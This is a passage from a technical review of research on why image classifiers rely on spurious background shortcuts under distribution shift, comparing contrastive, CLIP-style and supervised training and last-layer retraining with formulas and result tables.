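Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their random graph may be unrealistic. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves transfer for more general graphs without the requirement on $\beta$. It assumes that different clusters are weakly linked overall, but that each target class is linked much more strongly to the same class in the source than to any other source class. For example, photographs of dogs must be linked more strongly to sketches of dogs than to sketches of cats, but they may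 be linked even more strongly to photographs of cats.

Their proof uses a special classifier in place of the usual probe. It averages the source representations of each class $i$ to obtain a vector $b_i$, then assigns an input $x$ to the class with the largest value of

$$f(x)^\top \Sigma^{t-1} b_i,$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation, $\Sigma$ is its second-moment matrix over the unlabelled data and $t$ is a whole number. This score approximates the chance that a random walk of $t$ steps through the graph, starting at $x$, ends in source class $i$. A walk that starts at a photograph of a dog is more likely to reach the sketches of dogs. If $t$ is too large, however, the walk forgets where it began.

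On Living17, the classifier with $t = 2$ reached 72.0% target accuracy, compared with 54.7% for an ordinary source probe on the same representation. On Entity30, the figures were 65.1% and 46.4%. Neither classifier was given target labels. The representations therefore contained much more transferable information than the ordinary probe used.

Garg and colleagues object that transfer is imperfect in practice. As the previous section reported, source probes on contrastive features perform well below target probes, and self-training narrows the gap. Weight comparisons by Shen and colleagues also suggest that transfer is imperfect. On Living17, classifiers trained separately on source and target labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, far above the 0.02 or less between class and domain classifiers but far below 1.

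This evidence counts against perfect transfer, but it does not refute the connectivity theorems, which guarantee accurate transfer only under their assumptions. The more basic difference is in the source data. In the example with clocks and butterflies, every labelled image is a sketch, so the domain feature is constant and cannot predict the label. In the model of Garg and colleagues, the shortcut varies with the label within the source data, so using it helps a source probe predict the label.

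Garg and colleagues also state that the connectivity assumptions fail in their model, and Example 1 shows why. Random rescaling preserves signs, and all 20 shortcut coordinates of a source input have the same sign. A target input can share a view with a source input only if its 20 shortcut coordinates also all have the same sign, which happens for about one in 500,000 inputs. The graph therefore has almost no links between the domains. The linear encoder still transfers to some extent because it must apply the same weights to every input.

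HaoChen and colleagues' classifier would help only a little in Example 1. If we scale each learned feature as their loss does, setting $t = 2$ raises the amplification ratio from 0.60 to 0.84 and target accuracy from 62% to 66%. Larger values of $t$ reduce the influence of $\phi_2$ until only $\phi_1$ matters and target accuracy reaches 75%. But they never correct the sign of $\phi_2$, because the class averages still come from source data in which the shortcut matches every label.

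## Do models that contrast images with text behave in the same way?

In the methods covered so far, a positive pair is usually two altered copies of one image. CLIP pairs each image with its caption, so the caption determines what the two views share, rather than the augmentation. In a linear theory, this can strengthen the invariant feature relative to the shortcut without unlabelled target images, as long as captions describe how one cow differs from another. In tests on photographs, however, CLIP and its successors still rely on backgrounds.

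### What a caption keeps

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Within each batch, training makes an image's representation more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions. To classify an image, a practitioner writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. This method, called zero-shot classification, uses no source labels, so there is no source probe that could learn the shortcut from them.

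Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analyse a linear version. An image and its caption both come from the same list of underlying features $z$, though the caption may leave some out. With linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, the similarity between an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ is approximately proportional to

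$$z^\top C z',$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance, over the training pairs, between feature $i$ in images and feature $j$ in captions.

If captions never mention grass, and grass is unrelated to anything they do mention, its covariance with every caption feature is zero. Keeping it then doesn't help the image encoder match images to captions, whereas training on pairs of crops from the same image would preserve it. If captions do mention grass, CLIP also keeps it, but mainly because it helps match images to the word "grass".

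A shortcut is harder to remove because it is correlated with the class. If most cows stand on grass, grass in the image tends to appear with the word "cow" in the caption, even when no caption mentions grass, so grass raises the image's similarity to "a photo of a cow". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers drops by 69.1% when there is no baby in the image.

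### Contrasting cows with other cows

Xue and colleagues call their first mechanism intra-class contrasting. A batch may contain images of several cows, and the loss separates each cow's image from the other cows' captions. If all the cows stand on grass, the grass doesn't help distinguish them, but size and colour can if the captions describe them. A supervised classifier is trained to give all these images the same label, so telling them apart doesn't reduce its loss.

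In their model, the invariant feature is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, which represents differences between individual animals. The shortcut varies much less and nearly always matches the label in training, but is independent of it in the target. In the zero-shot score, the amplification ratio is

$$\frac{1+\sigma^2}{2p-1},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the shortcut matches the label in training. The individual variation therefore counts in favour of the invariant feature, whereas whitening would scale a high-variance feature down.

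Xue and colleagues prove that target accuracy is at least 81% when $\sigma = 1$, a setting where no classifier can exceed 85%. Accuracy is 69% on images whose background contradicts the label. A supervised classifier with more input dimensions than training examples scores at most two thirds overall and at most one third on the images with contradicting backgrounds.

These results assume that the shortcut and the invariant feature have equally strong average signals. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the same loss but make the shortcut's average signal $\mu$ times as strong as the invariant feature's. They prove that CLIP misclassifies at least about half of the contradictory images once $\mu$ reaches $(\sigma^2+2)/2$, or 1.5 in this example. The proof uses the wrong covariance and average size for the shortcut, but the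 conclusion still holds with the values that follow from the definitions, which lower the threshold to about 1.41.

The table gives the accuracy on contradictory images that follows from these definitions when $\sigma = 1$ and the shortcut almost always matches the label in training.

| Strength of the shortcut, $\mu$ | Captions describe the individual animal | Captions only name the animal |
|---|---|---|
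| 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 11% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% |

As the shortcut gets stronger, the amplification ratio falls from 2 to 1 in the middle column and from 1 to 0.5 in the right-hand one. Detailed captions double the ratio at every strength, but against the strongest background this only raises it to 1, so the two theorems are compatible. Removing every mention of the background from the captions would not change any of the six figures, because the prompt names only the animal.

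### Learning about one class from the captions of another

The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, depends on captions that mention more than the main subject. In an example from Xue and colleagues, most photographs labelled "tree" show green leaves, but a picture of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background. If the caption mentions the tree, CLIP learns that trees need not be green. A supervised network doesn't learn this from the picture because it is given only the label "wolf".

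Their model has $m$ pairs of classes. Each pair has its own invariant feature of size 1 and its own shortcut of size $\alpha$, and both also appear in images of other classes at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual size, independently of each other. These appearances raise the amplification ratio from $1/\alpha$ to

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\beta^2}{\alpha}.$$

If $\beta^2 m$ is large enough, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the target is 100%. For $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, the supervised classifier gets at most 60%. CLIP can reach 100%, but only with more than 1,792 pairs of classes, so it needs a very diverse dataset to overcome a strong shortcut.

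It also requires thorough captions. Suppose each caption names the main subject and mentions each other feature with probability $\pi$. With 3,000 pairs of classes, perfect accuracy requires $\pi$ to be above about 0.60, and below that value accuracy is at most 50%. At $\pi = 0$ the caption is just a label, and the advantage disappears.

### Do richer captions help in practice?

Xue and colleagues tested the effect of caption detail using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In 99.5% of training images, digits from 0 to 4 appeared on one of three shades of blue, and digits from 5 to 9 on a shade of red. The test images had random background colours. Contrastive training was more accurate than supervised training when the captions specified the exact digit. Consistent with the theory, accuracy fell substantially when the captions gave only the digit's group, but changed little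 when they named the exact shade of the background.

They also trained on two sets of captioned photographs, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested on six altered versions of ImageNet. For a given accuracy on ordinary images, models trained with the CLIP loss were more accurate on the altered images than supervised models were. However, the CLIP models were less accurate on ordinary images, so the two approaches had similar accuracy on the altered sets. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced robustness.

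These models were small networks on top of frozen, already pretrained encoders. Removing the contrast between images of the same class had no evident effect on them, but it reduced robustness when the researchers trained encoders from scratch. The altered ImageNets also differ from the original in many ways besides shortcuts, so they test the proposed mechanisms only indirectly.

Another explanation is that CLIP benefits more from its training images than from its loss or captions. Xue and colleagues attribute this view to an empirical study by Fang and colleagues (2022) and argue that image diversity is only part of the cause. Similarity between training and test images does not seem to be the whole explanation either. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that models retrained without the training images most similar to the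 test sets lost little accuracy.

Adding labels can reduce robustness. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that a classifier trained on 16 labelled images per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust to distribution shifts, as expected of a probe trained on source data.

### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstate CLIP's robustness because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. They built CounterAnimal to expose the shortcuts that CLIP learns from captioned web images.

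1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs for each of a range of ImageNet's animal classes from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations.
2. They removed unclear or mislabelled photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand.
3. They ran a CLIP model on each class and kept the classes whose accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds.
4. For each class, they put the background with the highest accuracy in an "easy" group and the one with the lowest in a "hard" group.

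The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Easy backgrounds are generally common ones. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. The table compares several of them with networks trained on ImageNet labels. ViT stands for vision transformer. The last number in a ViT model's name is its patch size, and smaller patches give finer detail. DataComp and DFN are filtered collections of captioned images.

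| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Captions, LAION-400M (used for selection) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | Captions, OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions, OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions, DFN | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
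| ViT-L/14 | Captions, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on filtered data had smaller drops. More captioned images alone did not reliably help.

To isolate the effect of the loss, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine kinds of object with coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had the background colour assigned to that class. In the test set, objects appeared with colours assigned to other classes. Before fine-tuning, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 scored 71.2% on the test set. Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss reduced this to 21.0% when captions named only the object and to 1.7% when they also named the colour. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. With a ResNet, all three methods scored below 6%.

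Wang and colleagues conclude that the CLIP loss offers no additional robustness. But their captions follow a fixed template and never describe the individual object, so they don't distinguish objects of the same class. The theory of Xue and colleagues predicts little benefit from intra-class contrasting in this case. The same limitation applies to Wang and colleagues' follow-up experiment with coloured digits, where captions perfectly encoded the digit and colour and the two kinds of training performed almost equally.

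### Is the comparison with ImageNet models fair?

Wang and colleagues wanted to test CLIP's own shortcuts, so they kept backgrounds on which one CLIP model did badly. This selection works against CLIP, because other CLIP models trained on similar web data probably share some of that model's weaknesses. Their test shows that CLIP has shortcuts that affect ImageNet models less, but not that CLIP relies more on shortcuts overall. Choosing photographs by the errors of an ImageNet model could favour CLIP.

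The ImageNet networks also trained on labels for exactly these animals, whereas CLIP had to recognise them from their names. This gives the ImageNet networks higher accuracy on the easy group in many of the comparisons. In the table's two pairs with nearly equal accuracy on the easy group, CLIP is less accurate on the hard group by 4.4 points (the ViT-B/16 trained on DFN) and 1.6 points (the ViT-L/14). Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold after adjusting for overall accuracy, but the remaining difference is much smaller than the difference between the raw drops.

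Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, question whether backgrounds cause the drops at all. Flamingos in the two groups of photographs, for example, also differ in pose. The researchers hid sets of similar image patches from a CLIP model to find which regions supported its prediction, then checked whether those regions lay on the animal or the background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background drove only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors. Background-driven errors therefore account for about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

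That estimate may be too low. The method finds the regions that support the predicted class, but not the regions that lead the model to choose it over another class. If both "jaguar" and "cheetah" match the animal well and grass leads the model to choose "cheetah", the method can still attribute the error to the animal.

### Tests of newer encoders

Image-text encoders tested in 2025 and 2026 still use backgrounds, but it is unclear whether they do so more than comparable supervised networks. Agarwal and colleagues built a more controlled test, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. They evaluated 18 encoders, including SigLIP 2, a newer model with a different contrastive loss.

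| Encoder | Accuracy with varied backgrounds | Errors driven by background | Background errors as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14, 224 pixels | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |

The newer encoders are more accurate, mostly because they make fewer errors unrelated to the background. Making the object smaller raised the share of errors due to the background to between 28% and 51% across the 18 encoders. Image editing can distort the object, so the accuracies reflect more than the change of background.

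In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report zero-shot worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, close to guessing between two classes. They also measured how closely the representation of a scene matches the sum of separate representations of its object and background. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for supervised networks of similar size. They suggest that image-text encoders strongly encode backgrounds, but note that these encoders place all natural images in a narrow range of directions, which would raise the score even for unrelated images.

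Changing the representation directly gives clearer evidence. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) removed background components from CLIP's representations and raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. CLIP had therefore encoded the birds well enough to classify many more of them correctly, but information about the background interfered.

Other tests favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP is better than linear classifiers at distinguishing true members of an ImageNet class from images that contain only a shortcut, but worse when a class name is ambiguous or the image contains misleading text. The shortcuts include 50 previously documented artefacts as well as cases found by examining CLIP, so their selection may again affect the comparison.

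Zaazou and Thomas reduced an encoder's reliance on backgrounds by pasting each object onto many random backgrounds and training the encoder to represent all the resulting images the same way. Source probes on this encoder exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even when the background matched the bird in every labelled training image. Like other targeted augmentations, this method requires knowing the shortcut, but not labelled examples of birds on the wrong background.

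## Does out-of-distribution failure lie in the features or in the classifier on top?

Like CLIP on Waterbirds, a network trained on labels may encode an object well and still misclassify it because of the background. Several research groups argue that such networks have good enough features but the classifier on top weights them badly. Others find that the features themselves fail in a new domain. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides start from different networks and train the final classifier on different labels.

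### Why supervised training relies on shortcuts

A network can rely on a shortcut that sometimes fails if it memorises the exceptions. On Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the "wrong" background. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) enlarged models well beyond the size needed to fit every training example. Average test error fell, but error on minority groups, such as birds against the "wrong" background, could rise. In a linear setting, they trace this to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. The effect depends on the relative sizes of the majority and minority groups and on how clear the shortcut's signal is.

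*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes the same problem geometrically. Suppose the shortcut takes the values $\pm B$, and let $S_{\min}$ be the training examples where it contradicts the label. A maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Fitting only $S_{\min}$ with the invariant features may take a much shorter weight vector than fitting the whole training set $S$. This difference in length is the geometric skew, and when it is large, the maximum-margin classifier must rely on the shortcut.

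A short calculation shows why. Give the shortcut a weight of $1/B$, which supplies a margin of 1 on the majority examples and $-1$ on the minority. The invariant weights then need a margin of 2 on the minority and only 0 on the rest. Let $\tilde v$ be the shortest invariant weight vector with a margin of 1 on the minority and at least 0 elsewhere. The squared length of the whole solution is

$$\frac{1}{B^2} + 4\,\lVert \tilde v \rVert^2 .$$

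If squared length grows in proportion to the number of examples that need a margin, then with a 5% minority the second term is about a fifth of the length needed to use the invariant features alone. The first term is also small when the shortcut is strong.

Giving minority examples more weight in the loss does not change this solution, because the maximum margin depends only on which examples are present. Removing majority examples does change it, which fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that subsampling the majority lowered minority error in large models where upweighting the minority did not.

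Nagarajan and colleagues also identify a statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a finite time. If an invariant feature equals the label and an equally large shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples, gradient descent on the exponential loss brings the shortcut's weight to near $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 1.47, while the invariant weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. The amplification ratio therefore rises without limit, but going from 2 to 10 takes more than 100,000 times as long as reaching 2.

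Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates made networks more robust to shortcuts across a wide range of architectures and datasets, and increased their use of invariant features. They link the effect to confident mistakes on examples that contradict the shortcut.

These linear arguments treat both features as equally easy to compute. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), the invariant feature is harder to compute than the shortcut. The label depends on whether two inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, differ, which is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule that no weighted sum of the inputs can express. The shortcut is a third input that contradicts the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

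LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the majority with a large margin, those examples contribute little to further learning. If exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the XOR signal stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions after roughly as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

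Their simulations turned out differently when $\lambda$ was a larger, fixed share. Some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut, so the network split into two groups of neurons. In a simplified model of one neuron, the XOR signal initially grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

Compared with 10% exceptions, that rate is about four times lower with 1% and 29 times lower with 0.1%. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full analysis of this case open.

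Some reliance on a shortcut can also improve performance when the test data resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between this reliance and in-distribution test loss. It measures reliance by the covariance between an image's label and the model's output after the object in the image is replaced with an unrelated one.

### What last-layer retraining recovers

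If a network has learned both features, replacing only its final classifier might be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, test this with a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new linear classifier on a small dataset in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common.

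The new classifier resembles a target probe, because it is trained on labeled data in which the correlation no longer holds. The table compares the new classifier with GroupDRO, which uses group labels for the entire training set. MultiNLI and CivilComments are text datasets. The mean accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, retrained last layer | Worst group, GroupDRO | Mean, ordinary training | Mean, retrained last layer |
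|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining matched or nearly matched GroupDRO on three datasets and fell three points short on MultiNLI. It lowered mean accuracy on all four, as expected if the shortcut is useful on data like the training set.

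Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned to recognise birds. They trained one on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird type always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. But the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they may have learned the useful features before training on Waterbirds.

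For a test without pretraining, they stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder image and made the digit the shortcut. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a probe trained on balanced data could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the match was perfect, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet the probe still did well if the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing, though not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Shi, Torr and colleagues found a similar failure with digits beside photographs, where even a target probe on supervised features was barely above chance.

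LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that last-layer retraining works by finding the neurons that learned the signal and giving them more weight. Their simulations suggest that exceptions matter because, when they are extremely rare, few neurons may have learned the signal.

*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for domains that differ in visual style or in where the images came from. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet on several source domains and froze it. They then trained a linear classifier on labelled images from both the source and target domains and tested it on other target images. Its accuracy was about 10–15% above the best existing methods, which had no target labels. It usually came close to the accuracy of an entire network trained with target labels, though it was about five points lower on a few domains. A linear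 classifier trained the same way on the pretrained features, before fine-tuning, did not reliably do well, so ordinary supervised training on the source domains had improved the features.

Specialised training may not improve features much over ordinary training. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of both ordinary networks and networks trained for group robustness. Across several image and text problems, the ordinary networks' features were highly competitive. Architecture and pretraining strongly affected feature quality, so it is risky to generalise from one pretrained network to supervised training as a whole.

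Retraining the last layer has limits even with favourable labels. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data. They found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. On images where the two conflict, retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%.

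### Networks that imitate good features

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trained a student network from random weights to reproduce the representations of a pretrained teacher, usually CLIP, on source images. It then trained a source probe on each of the two networks. The new-domain figures for ImageNet are averages over five altered test sets.

| Teacher and dataset | Source, teacher | Source, student | New domain, teacher | New domain, student |
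|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16, ImageNet | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, Camelyon17 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 92.9% | 89.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, DomainNet | 87.0% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 64.8% |

The students were more robust than networks trained only on source labels, but they lagged well behind their teachers in new domains. Zhang and colleagues infer that the imitation succeeded from the similar source accuracy of students and teachers. Their source accuracy was similar for the ResNets on ImageNet and for Camelyon17, but on DomainNet the student was nine points behind on source data, so part of its deficit in new domains comes from poor imitation.

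They also argue that shortcuts cannot explain the gap, since any shortcut in the teacher's representation should affect both networks alike. But a student can match its teacher's output using different features. If nearly every cow in the source images stands on grass, a student that detects grass can imitate a teacher that detects cows, and their outputs will differ only on images where one appears without the other, such as a cow on a beach.

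Zhang and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call feature contamination. In their model, some features predict the label in every domain. Background features are unrelated to the label even in the source domain, so they are not shortcuts in the sense used so far. Their values lie between 0 and 1 in training and become negative in the new domain.

The problem comes from the neurons' nonlinearity. A standard (ReLU) neuron outputs zero when its weighted input is negative, and during training many neurons come to respond to only one class. An example of that class raises the neuron's weight on every background feature present. An example of the other class would lower those weights, but the neuron is inactive for that class, so its weights do not change. If a background feature averages 1/2 and the neuron's own class makes up half the data, that class's average push on the weight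 is 1/4, and nothing offsets it. In a linear network, the other class contributes $-1/4$ and the two cancel.

After training, the error on source data approaches zero, but the loss in the new domain remains substantial. The reversed background lowers a neuron's input and can switch the neuron off, so that it no longer detects useful features. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks do not accumulate background features in this way, so the amplification theorem of Garg and colleagues, which assumes a linear encoder, cannot account for this failure.

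The proof covers two-layer networks and a severe shift, and it relies on background features with a nonzero average. The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that neurons in trained students respond selectively to a few classes, and that a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with an uninformative red border learned visibly different colour features.

They conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps background features but places them in separate linear directions, where they interfere less. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a linear classifier identified the domain with 0.19% error from the features of a CLIP ResNet-50 and 1.02% error from those of a supervised one. When sketches were the target domain, linear probes trained on the source domains scored 85.7% with the CLIP features and 76.5% with the supervised features. This agrees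 with Shen and colleagues' finding that class and domain can occupy separate directions, but it is a single comparison and both domain error rates are tiny.

### Do the two sides conflict?

The experiments differ in ways that affect their results.

| Study | Change between domains | Starting weights | Labels for the final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Known shortcut, with the same groups in new proportions | Mostly pretrained | Balanced groups |
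| Rosenfeld and colleagues | New styles or image collections | Pretrained | Source and target together |
| Zhang and colleagues | New styles, locations or hospitals | Random, then trained to imitate a pretrained network | Source only |
| Garg and colleagues | New subclasses, styles or years | Random | Source or target, compared separately |

Kirichenko and Rosenfeld measured how well a classifier can do when it is trained with labels that break the correlation or come from the target domain, while Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers without such labels. A student network could fail that test and still contain enough information for a probe trained on target labels to succeed. Zhang and colleagues did not train such a probe, so their result does not contradict the claim that retraining the last layer is enough. However, if neurons switch off in the new domain, retraining the last layer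 could not recover the information they no longer pass on.

The probe results of Garg and colleagues partly support both positions. The gap between source and target probes is a failure of the classifier, but contrastive pretraining also raised target-probe accuracy by 14 points, so the supervised features were limiting accuracy too. However, Garg and colleagues avoided ImageNet weights, on which the strongest evidence for supervised features depends, and some of the 14-point gain may come from using target images in pretraining.

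The papers therefore disagree directly only about supervised networks without broad pretraining, which is a narrower disagreement than their titles suggest. For those networks, whether the failure lies in the features or the classifier seems to depend on how often the shortcut fails in training and how hard the invariant feature is to learn. It also depends on the kind of shift. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work by Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that different shifts call for retraining different groups of layers.

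### Present but too weak

A representation can contain the invariant feature weakly or strongly, and relative amplification measures how strongly. It is the amplification ratio divided by the ratio of the two signals in the source data. For the source probe on all the contrastive outputs in Example 1, relative amplification is about 5, which gives a target accuracy of only 62%. Reaching 90% accuracy would require an amplification ratio of 2.6 and a relative amplification of about 23.

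Amplification may be unnecessary when a few hundred balanced, labelled examples are available, because retraining the last layer on them can correct for a shortcut feature that is scaled too strongly relative to the invariant one. Without those examples, out-of-distribution performance depends heavily on how much pretraining has strengthened the invariant feature.

Rosenfeld and colleagues developed DARE, which rescales the features to try to find a better classifier without target labels. DARE whitens each source domain separately, then trains one classifier on all of them, with a constraint that stops a domain's average features from affecting predictions. It adjusts the target's features using the average of the source domains' adjustments. Its average accuracy was higher than that of an ordinary classifier on the same features by 3.2 points on Office-Home, 2.3 on DomainNet and 1.0 on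 PACS, but 0.2 points lower on VLCS. These gains are much smaller than the 10–15% that target labels made possible, so the classifier trained on source labels did not use most of the usable information in the features.
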